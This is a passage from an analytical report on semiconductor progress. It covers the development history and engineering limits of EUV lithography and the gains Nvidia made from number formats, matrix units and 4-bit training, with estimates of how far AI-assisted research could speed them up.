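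Chip designers also depend on the process design kit, which contains the rules and transistor models they need for a new node. Intel finished version 0.5 of the kit for its 14A node by July 2026 and planned version 0.9 for October. Later versions are more reliable partly because engineers fit the models to measurements from new test wafers. An AI designer could start using an early version within minutes of its release, but might have to revise the design when later measurements changed the models.

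Each company keeps its yield data secret from its competitors, so an AI system at Samsung could learn from Samsung's 3 nm failures but not from TSMC's successes. If the companies pooled their data, automated researchers could help the weaker ones catch up without repeating every experiment. This would increase the supply of advanced chips but would not necessarily improve the best process.

The chip technology feedback loop depends most on progress at the leading company, where existing records help less. Data from N2 can speed up A16, which uses a similar transistor, just as 18A seems to have helped 14A. After a future switch to carbon nanotubes or exotic semiconductors, far fewer existing records would be relevant. AI researchers could reason from physics and older processes about what might go wrong, but the first data on how the new transistors fail in a full manufacturing process would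 have to come from new wafers.

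## Extreme ultraviolet lithography, what was calculated and what had to be built

Intel relied on quadruple patterning at 10 nm because its lithography machines could not print such fine lines in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can, but they reached volume production only in 2019, four years after Intel's original date for 10 nm. The companies that developed EUV could work out some parts of it on computers, but other parts required them to build equipment and run it for years.

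### Why chipmakers wanted light of 13.5 nm

A lithography machine prints the mask's pattern on one field of at most 26 by 33 mm, then moves the wafer and prints the next. The narrowest line it can print has a width of about

width = k × λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which is larger when the optics focus light onto the wafer from a wider range of angles. The factor k depends on the rest of the process. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) gives typical values of 0.3 to 0.4 for k and a theoretical minimum of 0.25.

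Immersion lithography uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35, so even at the minimum k it cannot print lines narrower than 36 nm in one exposure. The finest wires in Intel's 10 nm process were about half that width. Extreme ultraviolet lithography has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so with an NA of 0.33 and a k of 0.32, its limit is 13 nm.

*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, reports that early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm. They settled on 13.5 nm because hot tin emits it strongly. Mirrors made of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers also reflect it well. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

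### From the first image to the first phone

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images to a sceptical audience in 1986. Their resolution was 4 micrometres. By 1990, AT&T had printed patterns down to 50 nm, according to *EUV Lithography*. Both teams used light from synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators.

In the United States, Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote a 30-page proposal over the Christmas break of 1987. The audience disliked it when he presented it at a conference. But a week later Bill Brinkman of Bell Labs called him, then persuaded the Department of Energy to fund the research. Intel and other chipmakers later formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay the national laboratories to continue the research.

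ASML started its own programme under Jos Benschop in 1997 and began working with the American consortium in 1999. It shipped two prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. The German company Zeiss made the mirrors, and Cymer, in San Diego, developed the light source. The first product with an EUV-made chip was a phone that Samsung sold in 2019.

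The cost is known only roughly. Industry and governments had spent $15 billion to $20 billion by April 2014, according to Nanowerk (2014). DV Hardware later reported analysts' estimates of more than $20 billion. Neither source explains what the totals include.

Benschop once forecast volume production in 2006, and later admitted publicly that he was 13 years off. *EUV Source Power Reported Up*, an account of an early industry workshop, gives 2009 as the expected date. Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* gives about 2010, and says the weak light source was by far the main reason for the delay. In November 2013, ASML still hoped that chipmakers would adopt EUV at 10 nm. Doing so might have spared Intel much of its trouble.

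### Mirrors and mask correction

Optical design suits calculation because engineers know the laws of light very well. Before anyone makes a mirror, they can trace rays through a set of mirrors to predict the image and calculate how much light will get through. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) gives a peak reflectivity of 67% for each mirror, so ten reflections leave only about 2% of the light (0.67¹⁰).

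Making the mirrors was still physical work, and ASML had expected it to be the hardest part of the project. Hofman writes that the work quickly dropped off the list of critical problems once Zeiss showed it could produce them.

Computers replaced far more trials in mask correction. A mask with exactly the intended shapes prints the wrong ones, because light spreads around small features, rounding corners and shortening lines. Engineers therefore distort the mask so that the printed shapes come out right, a step called optical proximity correction. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe how a program does this at Nvidia and imec, a Belgian research centre:

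1. The program divides the edges of every shape into short segments and simulates what the current mask would print.
2. It measures how far each printed edge is from its target.
3. It estimates how strongly each printed edge responds to the mask and proposes a correction. If an edge is 3 nm out of place and moves 1.5 nm for every nanometre of change in the mask, the program shifts that segment by 2 nm.
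4. It checks that the new shapes are not too narrow or too close together to manufacture.
5. It accepts the moves that pass and starts again with the new mask.

The conventional version of this procedure ran for 16 rounds. Without simulation, each round would need a new mask and a test wafer. Mask makers expected an advanced mask to take 9.5 days, so 16 rounds would take five months for a single layer, and someone would have to measure billions of edges. Simulation removes nearly all of these trials, though engineers still need some wafers to calibrate it.

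### Faster correction with GPUs and machine learning

Simulating the image takes about half the running time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also moved the geometry calculations, including manufacturing checks and edge measurements, onto Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). They trained a neural network to predict the final position of each segment. Starting from that prediction halves the number of rounds, and the ordinary procedure still checks and finishes the mask.

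| Correction | Speed with GPUs | Speed with GPUs and the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| For perfect focus only | 34 times | 57 times |
| For perfect and imperfect focus | 14 times | 24 times |

All four figures are relative to conventional processors that correct only for perfect focus. They leave out the time spent training the network.

The researchers also made masks and printed wafers with them. Correcting for imperfect focus widened the usable focus range from 59 nm to 80 nm and reduced the average error in line width from 3.7 nm to 3.0 nm. That correction had required too much computation to be practical on conventional processors, so using GPUs made the manufacturing process more tolerant of focus errors. However, Nvidia sells the GPUs and has a commercial interest in the result, and the test patterns covered only 22 mm², less than 3% of a full field.

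Faster correction would shorten chip development by much less than these numbers suggest. The researchers estimate that 40,690 conventional servers could correct 30 full layers a day. At that rate, correcting an 80-layer chip would take under three days, while the wafers take about 120 days. A company with a tenth as many servers would save up to four weeks. Otherwise, the main benefits are lower costs and better masks.

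Inverse lithography could benefit from much more computing power. It lets the program choose almost any mask shape, including curves, instead of only adjusting the edges of the original design. This produces more accurate masks but typically takes about ten times as much computing. *MorphOPC* (2026) describes it as still too computationally demanding for full chips. To reduce the computing required, researchers are trying several kinds of machine learning, including neural networks with the physics of lithography built in and agents that learn to move mask edges by trial and error.

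### The tin light source

Cymer's source makes EUV light from molten tin. A nozzle fires 50,000 droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across, and a carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse spreads the tin into a wider, thinner target. The second heats it into a plasma that emits EUV light, and a curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and directs it into the rest of the machine.

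A brighter source exposes wafers faster. In July 2017, ASML announced that it had reached 250 W, the power chipmakers had long thought necessary to expose 125 wafers an hour, according to ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. The table separates customers' machines from laboratory results. Its 2007 figure comes from Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, the 2011 to 2016 figures from Fomenkov and colleagues, the 2019 figures from Fomenkov's slides, and the latest figure from Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

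| Year | Commercial machines | Laboratory demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | None | 30 W, unstable |
| 2011 | Up to 10 W | 30 W (2011–2012) |
| 2013 | No new figure | 50 W |
| 2014 | Over 40 W, later 80 W and 100 W | No new figure |
| 2015–2016 | No new figure | 210 W for one hour |
| 2017 | 250 W, shipping from the end of the year | 250 W |
| 2019 | 250 W | 500 W in bursts of 15 milliseconds |
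| February 2026 | 600 W, on high-NA machines | 1,000 W |

Between 2011 and 2017, the laser power reaching the tin rose from 8 kW to 21.5 kW, a factor of 2.7. The share of that power converted into useful EUV light rose from 0.8% to 6%, a factor of 7.5. The share held back to even out fluctuations between pulses fell from 45% to 10%, which increased output by a further factor of 1.6. Together these changes would increase EUV output 33-fold. The actual increase was 25-fold, so other losses probably grew.

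Simulation could have helped most with the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, which came largely from shaping the tin with the first pulse. Banine (2013), in *EUV lithography*, compared a plasma model with measurements from three laboratories. The model predicted the trends well without being fitted to the data, and gave a maximum efficiency of 5.5%. ASML's plan at the time assumed only 3.3% for a 250 W source, but ASML later reached 6%. The model's maximum was therefore slightly too low, but it correctly showed that efficiency could improve a lot.

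Reaching that efficiency still took four years of work on lasers, droplet generators and control systems. For example, each burst of plasma pushes and distorts the next droplet, so a more powerful source needs droplets that are farther apart and therefore faster. Engineers can calculate the spacing, but they have to build a nozzle that maintains it for weeks without clogging.

### Tin on the mirrors and dust on the masks

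The plasma also sprays tin at the collector mirror. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the tin down. Some of the hydrogen splits into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form a gas that pumps can remove. But that gas can break down and leave tin on the mirror again. More hydrogen absorbs more of the light, and designers typically accept a loss of 20% to 30%.

By 2013, a protective coating had increased the average life of a collector from 7 billion pulses to 42 billion. By 2019, according to Fomenkov, collectors were losing reflectivity a quarter as fast as in the first production model, even though the source was three times as powerful.

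Better collectors take longer to test because they degrade more slowly. At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take 5.6 hours. The first production model lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses, so it would lose 10% in about four days of continuous running. At the later rate of 0.15%, the same loss would take 15 days. More analysis cannot make the pulses come faster, though engineers could test several collectors at once or use small early changes to predict later losses.

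Masks need protection too, because a particle on the mask can print the same defect in every field. One solution is a pellicle, a very thin film that keeps particles away from the mask's surface. EUV light crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and on the way back. The film available in 2018 transmitted 83% of the light each time, so 69% got through both crossings.

The other solution is a cleaner machine. ASML's target was fewer than one new particle on the mask per 10,000 wafers. A machine that just missed this target would have about a 5% chance of processing 30,000 wafers without adding a particle. To be 95% confident that a machine met the target, engineers would therefore need it to process 30,000 wafers in a row without adding one, which takes ten days at 125 wafers an hour.

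### Resists and random defects

Each EUV photon has 14 times the energy of a photon of the older 193 nm light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. At 20 millijoules per cm², a typical dose in ASML's tests, about 1,360 photons land on a square 10 nm wide. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies randomly by about 6% between squares. About one square in a billion would absorb a third less light than intended. A chip has billions of features, so shortfalls this rare can still leave a contact closed or a wire broken.

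More light makes the edges of printed lines smoother but slows the machine down. Fomenkov's slides compare the resists available in different years. In 2013, printing 16 nm lines took 50 millijoules per cm² and left edges with a roughness of 4.4 nm. The 2017 resist needed only 21 millijoules, but its roughness was 5.5 nm. By 2019, both figures were better than in 2013, at 37 millijoules and 3.5 nm. Chemists had to make and expose each new resist to learn its dose and roughness.

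The dose also affected how powerful the source had to be. Planners at the early workshop expected 115 W to be enough for 120 wafers an hour, but ASML eventually needed more than twice that power for 125. The planners had probably assumed that resists would need much less light. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* still listed random defects among the open problems shortly before production began.

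### How much sooner EUV could have arrived

Better judgement might have avoided some of the delay. The American consortium began with six candidate approaches and rated them every six months. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, the tin plasma source started in last place and became the first choice only after several rounds. Developers did not select tin with a carbon dioxide laser for industrial use until 2006. Choosing it at the start could have saved years, but research changed the experts' minds, so more thinking alone might not have corrected the ranking.

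The engineers were also too optimistic. Danny Brown, who leads source engineering at ASML, says early successes made the problem look easier than it was. ASML at one point expected a 250 W source by 2013, but Cymer had reached only 55 W by then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography Is Brightening Up*. More accurate forecasts would have helped chipmakers plan but would not have made the source brighter.

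Benschop says that the team always had ideas for tackling each new problem, which suggests that a shortage of ideas did not hold up the work. ASML published his account, and a company is unlikely to dwell on its own confusion. But he also describes delays that had little to do with a lack of ideas. Chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn how to use the machines, partly because changes to the mask, the resist and the design software all affected one another.

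Money for EUV was short for long periods. In the 1990s, chipmakers had less reason to pay for it because older light sources still printed fine enough lines. In 2001, ASML gave its prototype only a small team and modest resources. The largest known injection of money came in 2012, when Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to fund EUV research for five years and bought stakes in ASML. Over roughly those five years, source power in customers' machines rose from about 10 W to 250 W. It is hard to say how much of this increase was due to the money, because ASML also bought Cymer in 2013 and the improved lasers were already in development.

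The table gives a rough estimate of what unlimited expert thinking could have achieved with the same funding. ASML shipped prototypes nine years after starting its programme and a 250 W source eleven years after that. The first products appeared about two years later. In Lam's etching contest, better choices made each trial two to three times as useful. The estimate assumes that expert thinking could similarly halve some of the development time, but not the last two years.

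| What takes half as long | Total time from 1997 | First products |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual history) | 22 years | 2019 |
| Work after the 2006 prototypes | 16.5 years | 2013–2014 |
| All machine development | 12 years | 2009 |

EUV would then have arrived five to ten years earlier, and development would have been 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The figure of one half is a guess. ASML went through four generations of machines between 2006 and 2017, so halving the work would mean getting the same result from about two. Much better plasma and resist models might have allowed that. Even a team that needed only one generation would have had to design, build and install the machines, and customers would have had to learn to use them.

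Starting earlier could have saved as much time as doing better research. Eleven years passed between Kinoshita's first images and ASML's programme, and more persuasive calculations might have shortened that gap. Hawryluk's proposal, which took only two weeks' work, led to a national research programme.

### High-NA machines and light sources in 2026

ASML's high-NA machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, so they can print lines as narrow as 8 nm instead of 13 nm. The usable range of focus shrinks with the square of the aperture, to about 36% of what it was. The optics also halve the area printed in one exposure, to about 430 mm². An AI processor of 800 mm² no longer fits, so designers have to divide it into smaller chips or the fab has to join two exposures accurately. ASML expects still larger apertures to print features of about 5 nm eventually (van de Kerkhof, 2023,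 *Sub-10 nm EUV Lithography at 1000 W power*).

Zeiss could calculate the new optics but had to invent a new way to make and measure the mirrors. In 2022, ASML planned to ship the first high-NA machines for research at the end of 2023 and expected volume production in 2025. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that high-NA was not yet ready for high-volume manufacturing, so this schedule has slipped too.

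The strongest light source that ASML supplies produces 600 W and is available only on high-NA machines. In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W source. It fires 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000 and shapes each droplet with two pulses before the main pulse. ASML technologist Michael Purvis told Reuters that the demonstration was not "a parlor trick" that worked only for a very short time, according to NL Times.

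When Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reported on the three-pulse source, no machine on sale used it and its droplet generator was still in development. ASML expects output to rise from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030. That would be roughly four years after the demonstration, compared with the two years Fomenkov gave as the historical norm. The increase would give chipmakers about 50% more exposures per machine, for research as well as production, but each test wafer would still spend most of its time waiting for other steps.

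ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines for making chips. China had built a prototype by December 2025, according to Reuters. In Japan, the light-source maker Gigaphoton demonstrated a rival 330 W tin source, more powerful than ASML's first production source. According to *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025), it never reached a factory because Gigaphoton had nobody to sell to. ASML had bought its source supplier, Cymer, and Japan's lithography companies had given up on EUV. Gigaphoton closed its development site in 2022 and gave the laser to Kyushu University.

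## Nvidia's gains from number formats and chip architecture

EUV took decades to develop, but Nvidia made its AI processors much faster in that time, partly by changing the arithmetic they perform. A designer who replaces 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit arithmetic can use an existing manufacturing process, so nobody has to invent an etching recipe or reduce the defect density of a new node. The remaining experiments are mostly training runs on computers, though the finished chip still needs masks and wafers.

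### How a chip stores a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the fraction bits give the digits. For example, 2.6 equals 1.3 × 2¹, so the exponent bits store the power 1 and the fraction bits store the closest available value to 0.3. More exponent bits extend the range, and more fraction bits improve the precision.

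| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | 2.6 becomes | Largest value | Smallest value above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | 2.5999999 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 2.5996 | 65,504 | 0.00000006 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 and 3 | 2.5 | 448 | 0.002 |
| FP4 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

Another 16-bit format, BF16, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. It covers nearly the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits, and AI companies often train models in it.

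FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A neural network's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are often much smaller than 0.5, so most would round to zero. Nvidia's NVFP4 format avoids this by dividing each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale before rounding (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025). If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 turns it into 6, the largest FP4 value. A weight of 0.013 becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the chip treats it as 0.015. A weight of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and still rounds to zero.

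Each 8-bit scale adds half a bit per number, bringing the total to 4.5 bits. A further scale for the whole matrix adds almost nothing.

### Why shorter numbers save area, energy and memory traffic

A circuit multiplies much as people do on paper, by combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits, counting a leading 1 that the chip doesn't store, so a multiplication involves 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of bits. FP16 has 11 significant bits and needs 121 pairs, about a fifth as many. FP4 has two and needs four pairs.

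Measured circuits follow this pattern. In the conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) said that in a 45 nm process, an FP32 multiplier takes up 4.7 times the area of an FP16 multiplier and uses 3.4 times the energy. A designer can therefore fit several FP16 multipliers into the space and power budget of one FP32 multiplier.

Smaller number formats also reduce memory traffic. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 39 GB in NVFP4. Nvidia's B200 processor can read 8 TB per second from its memory. To generate text for a single user, it has to read all the weights for each token (a word or part of a word), which takes 17.5 milliseconds at 16 bits and about 5 in NVFP4. Reading less data also saves energy. By Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times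 as much as multiplying it.

### Matrix units and sparsity

A processor spends energy fetching each instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers before it does any arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that needs a separate instruction for each such pair spends about 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic.

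A matrix unit does many of these calculations with one instruction. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices produces 16 results, each the sum of four products, so it takes 64 multiplications. The overhead per multiplication falls from 30 picojoules to about half a picojoule. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so they benefit more than most programs.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors support a fixed pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, which doubles their peak speed. A model benefits only if half its weights can be removed in this pattern without making it noticeably worse.

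### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

Dally's chart of Nvidia's processors begins in 2012 with the K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and reaches 4,000 trillion with the H100. Dally extended the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion, in a later talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). He also divided both gains into factors.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
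|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions, mainly matrix units | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Chip size | Not listed | 2 times |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

By this account, manufacturing provided a factor of only 2.5, or about 1.3 of the ten doublings up to the H100, but that figure probably leaves out much of what new nodes contributed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without matrix units, the H100 has a peak of about 67 trillion operations per second, 17 times the K20X's. Most of that increase came from having many more transistors and running them faster, which depended on better manufacturing. The other changes account for the remaining factor of about 60. On this calculation, manufacturing and larger chips provided about four of the ten doublings,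 and number formats, matrix units and sparsity provided about six.

The two calculations differ because the gains depend on one another. A new node makes room for more matrix units, so the extra speed could be credited to the node or to the units. The best evidence that design alone can produce large gains comes from chips made on nearly the same process. In Dally's chart, speed rises from 21 trillion operations per second for the P100 of 2016 to 261 trillion for the Quadro 8000 of 2018. TSMC made the first on its 16 nm process and the second on a refined version called 12 nm. Matrix units and 8-bit numbers provided most of that twelvefold gain.

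All of this is Nvidia's own account, and Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, which repeats the thousandfold figure, is a post on the company's blog. The chart compares peak speeds, using longer number formats for old chips and shorter ones for new chips. The H100's figure also assumes sparsity, so the gain for a model without it would be about 500-fold.

Measurements of real programs show smaller gains. On the chart, the A100 is ten times as fast as the V100 before it. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that the same upgrade made the language model BERT 2.1 times as fast and a recommendation system only 1.2 times as fast. Those programs probably did not use the 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity behind the chart's A100 figure. Dally reports that better software later brought speedups of up to 2.5 times on existing A100s.

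Nvidia has since made another gain without a new node, by giving more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. The GB200 version of Blackwell does FP4 arithmetic four times as fast as BF16, while its successor, the GB300, does it six times as fast.

### How training in 4 bits works

It is relatively easy to check whether a model can run with short numbers, because the model already exists. Training with them is harder to check, since rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes several precautions against this.

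- The training program keeps a main copy of every weight in FP32. If a weight of 3 should rise by 0.001, FP4 would lose the change.
- It rounds gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, at random. A gradient of 2.6 becomes 3 with a probability of 60% and 2 with a probability of 40%, so the average stays at 2.6. Always rounding to 3 would push the weights repeatedly in the same direction.
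- For some multiplications, it mixes the numbers in each block before rounding them. Without this step, one very large number would force a scale that turned the others into zero.
- It keeps about 15% of the layers in a longer format, mostly those near the end of the network. Training failed when every layer used FP4.

Nvidia tested this recipe on a 12-billion-parameter model and compared its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, with that of the same model trained in FP8. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues later combined Nvidia's recipe with newer methods that reduce rounding errors. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of these models, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token.

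| Work | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | How much higher the loss was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | BF16, in short test runs | Under 0.4% on average |

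The gap between 4-bit and BF16 training seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also reported this pattern, with a gap below 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and below 0.6% for one with 8 billion. Nvidia did not train a full BF16 version of the 550-billion-parameter model. Instead, it switched copies of the 4-bit model to BF16 at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. These tests used only about 1% as many tokens as the full run, and they cannot show how well a model trained in BF16 from the start would have performed.

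Even a small gap in loss can offset some of the savings. If doubling the computing used for training lowers the loss by 3.5%, making up a gap of 1% would take about 22% more computing, and a gap of 0.4% would take about 8% more.

The gap may matter less for what the models can do. In the 12-billion-parameter test, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, though, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model, Nvidia tried switching to 8 bits late in training, which improved the loss but not the test scores.

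The gain in speed can also be much smaller than the peak figures suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with NVFP4. Training as a whole ran only about 20% faster than with BF16. By Amdahl's law, the fourfold or sixfold speedup would produce this gain if it applied to only about a fifth of the work. The rest includes converting numbers to FP4 and calculations that stay in longer formats. Larger models probably gain more because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications.

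### Test runs instead of test wafers

Researchers can test a number format before anyone makes a chip that uses it. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, Nvidia's earlier work on 4-bit training simulated the format in software. The program rounded each number to a value the format allows, then did the arithmetic in a format with more bits. This kind of simulation can be nearly exact because people define the rounding rules, whereas an etching simulator needs measurements of how materials behave.

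The simulation cannot predict whether a large model will learn successfully, so researchers still have to train models. Short tests can mislead them. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens of training, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. When they used FP4 for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training failed only after 300 billion tokens.

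Some failures appear even later. The 550-billion-parameter model's loss began to rise sharply after about 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia traced this to a switch from FP32 to BF16 for adding up some gradients. BF16 has so few digits that adding 0.003 to 1 still gives 1, so small contributions disappeared. The engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model, restored FP32 for that step and continued.

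Training failed a second time at around 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Switching the whole model to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the main problem. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) earlier than planned let training continue, and Nvidia shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

These tests resemble short loops and full wafer runs, but more computing power can make them much faster. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4.8 × 10²² operations for a trillion tokens. A thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would finish in about 13 hours. A three-month wafer run takes more than 150 times as long. The 550-billion-parameter run would take the same thousand chips about 11 weeks, and several times as many chips could reduce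 that to a few weeks.

The supply of these experiments also grows as chips improve, unlike the supply of test wafers, so any limit on research speed would be much looser here. But if researchers keep training larger models, the tests needed to find the last failures will grow too.

### The chip still has to work

A finished design still needs masks and wafers. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time from writing a detailed description of the circuits to testing the first chip at about 18 months. Even if AI finished the design instantly, a company would wait more than four months for the first chips, and another four months if it had to correct a mistake. Development would be about four times as fast if the first attempt worked, and 2.6 times as fast if it took two attempts.

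Small test chips reduce the risk. In 2021, Nvidia researchers published the idea of giving each small group of numbers its own scale. They then had TSMC make a 5 nm chip to test it with 4-bit integers. The chip's area was 0.153 mm², about a five-thousandth of that of a large AI processor. The researchers could measure the scaling's energy overhead directly, and it was only 0.8% in one test. By 2024, Nvidia was selling Blackwell processors that used a similar method.

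### Why these gains will run out

Nvidia has halved the length of its numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4. It can do so only twice more, because a number needs at least one bit. If each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, a one-bit number takes up 1.5 bits and a four-bit number 4.5, so memory traffic would fall by at most a factor of three. Shorter numbers would also save little in the multipliers, because multiplying two FP4 numbers already combines only four pairs of bits.

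Matrix units offer even less room for further gains. The first ones removed most of the overhead, and in Dally's figures, what remains adds only 16% to 22% to the energy used for arithmetic. Removing the rest would reduce total energy by less than a fifth.

Memory also limits how much faster arithmetic can help. *Defying Moore* divides a program's time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. If these parts make up fractions a, b and d of the original time, and become A, B and D times as fast, then

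speedup = 1 / (a/A + b/B + d/D).

For a language model, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 0.64 of the running time, memory traffic 0.26 and delays 0.10. It estimates that moving an existing design from 12 nm to 3 nm would make arithmetic 14.5 times as fast without changing memory bandwidth. If delays improve by a factor of 2.6, the total speedup is 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6), or about 2.9. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, the speedup could not exceed about 3.8. Shorter numbers partly avoid this limit because they reduce memory traffic as well as arithmetic, but numbers can only be shortened so far.

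Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that every specialised chip eventually faces such a limit. They divide a chip's total gain by the gain expected from its transistors alone, and call the result the chip specialisation return. Bitcoin-mining chips became almost 600 times as fast per unit of area. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 300, and design for the remaining factor of about two. Graphics processors became 13 to 16 times as fast at drawing game images, and design contributed a factor of at most 1.6.

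They then projected how much further each kind of chip could improve by the end of transistor scaling, which they expected at 5 nm. The table includes FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can rearrange after buying them.

| Task and kind of chip | Past gain in speed | Remaining gain in speed | Remaining gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding video, dedicated chips | 64 times | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
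| Games, graphics processors | 16 times | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Recognising images, FPGAs | 22.5 times | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 600 times | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |

A post by SIGARCH, a computer architecture society, explains why Bitcoin mining offered so little room for improvement. Every miner has to calculate the same fixed function, so once engineers have a reasonable circuit for it, there are few ways to make it better. Graphics processors mostly gain from doing more calculations at once, which requires more transistors.

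AI researchers can change the calculation their chips perform, whereas Bitcoin miners can't. Rounding numbers to 4 bits would give a Bitcoin miner the wrong answer, but a neural network can often learn to work with the rounding. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that their neural-network data covered only four years and that a young field is harder to predict. They also expected transistor scaling to end at 5 nm, but TSMC has since started volume production at 2 nm. Their projections are therefore weak evidence of how much AI chips can improve, though their general argument still applies once researchers have tried most of the useful number formats and designs.

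### How much room new designs and models could leave

*Defying Moore* is more optimistic. It describes Galileo, a design that would remove the parts of a graphics processor that AI does not need and send data between its units more efficiently. According to the article's model, a 12 nm version could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use much newer processes. The article also estimates that a language-model chip has a disadvantage of up to 2.6 times at 12 nm compared with 5 nm. If both estimates are right, the same design at 5 nm could be at least 2.6 times as fast as the H100. But these results come from models and simulations of Galileo, and Nvidia has added 4-bit arithmetic since the H100.

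Dally expects about ten times more efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. One of his ideas is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. A 4-bit logarithmic format has a maximum rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format and 33% for whole numbers. But addition becomes harder because the chip has to convert the numbers back first.

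The small Nvidia test chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule, nearly ten times the 10 trillion that *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives for current chips. But the test ran at the chip's lowest voltage and used 4-bit matrices in which half the numbers were zero. The chip's slowest speed is less than a tenth of its fastest, so a company running chips this way would save electricity but might need many more of them. Most of the cost of a large AI processor would also come from parts that this test chip lacks, such as fast external memory.

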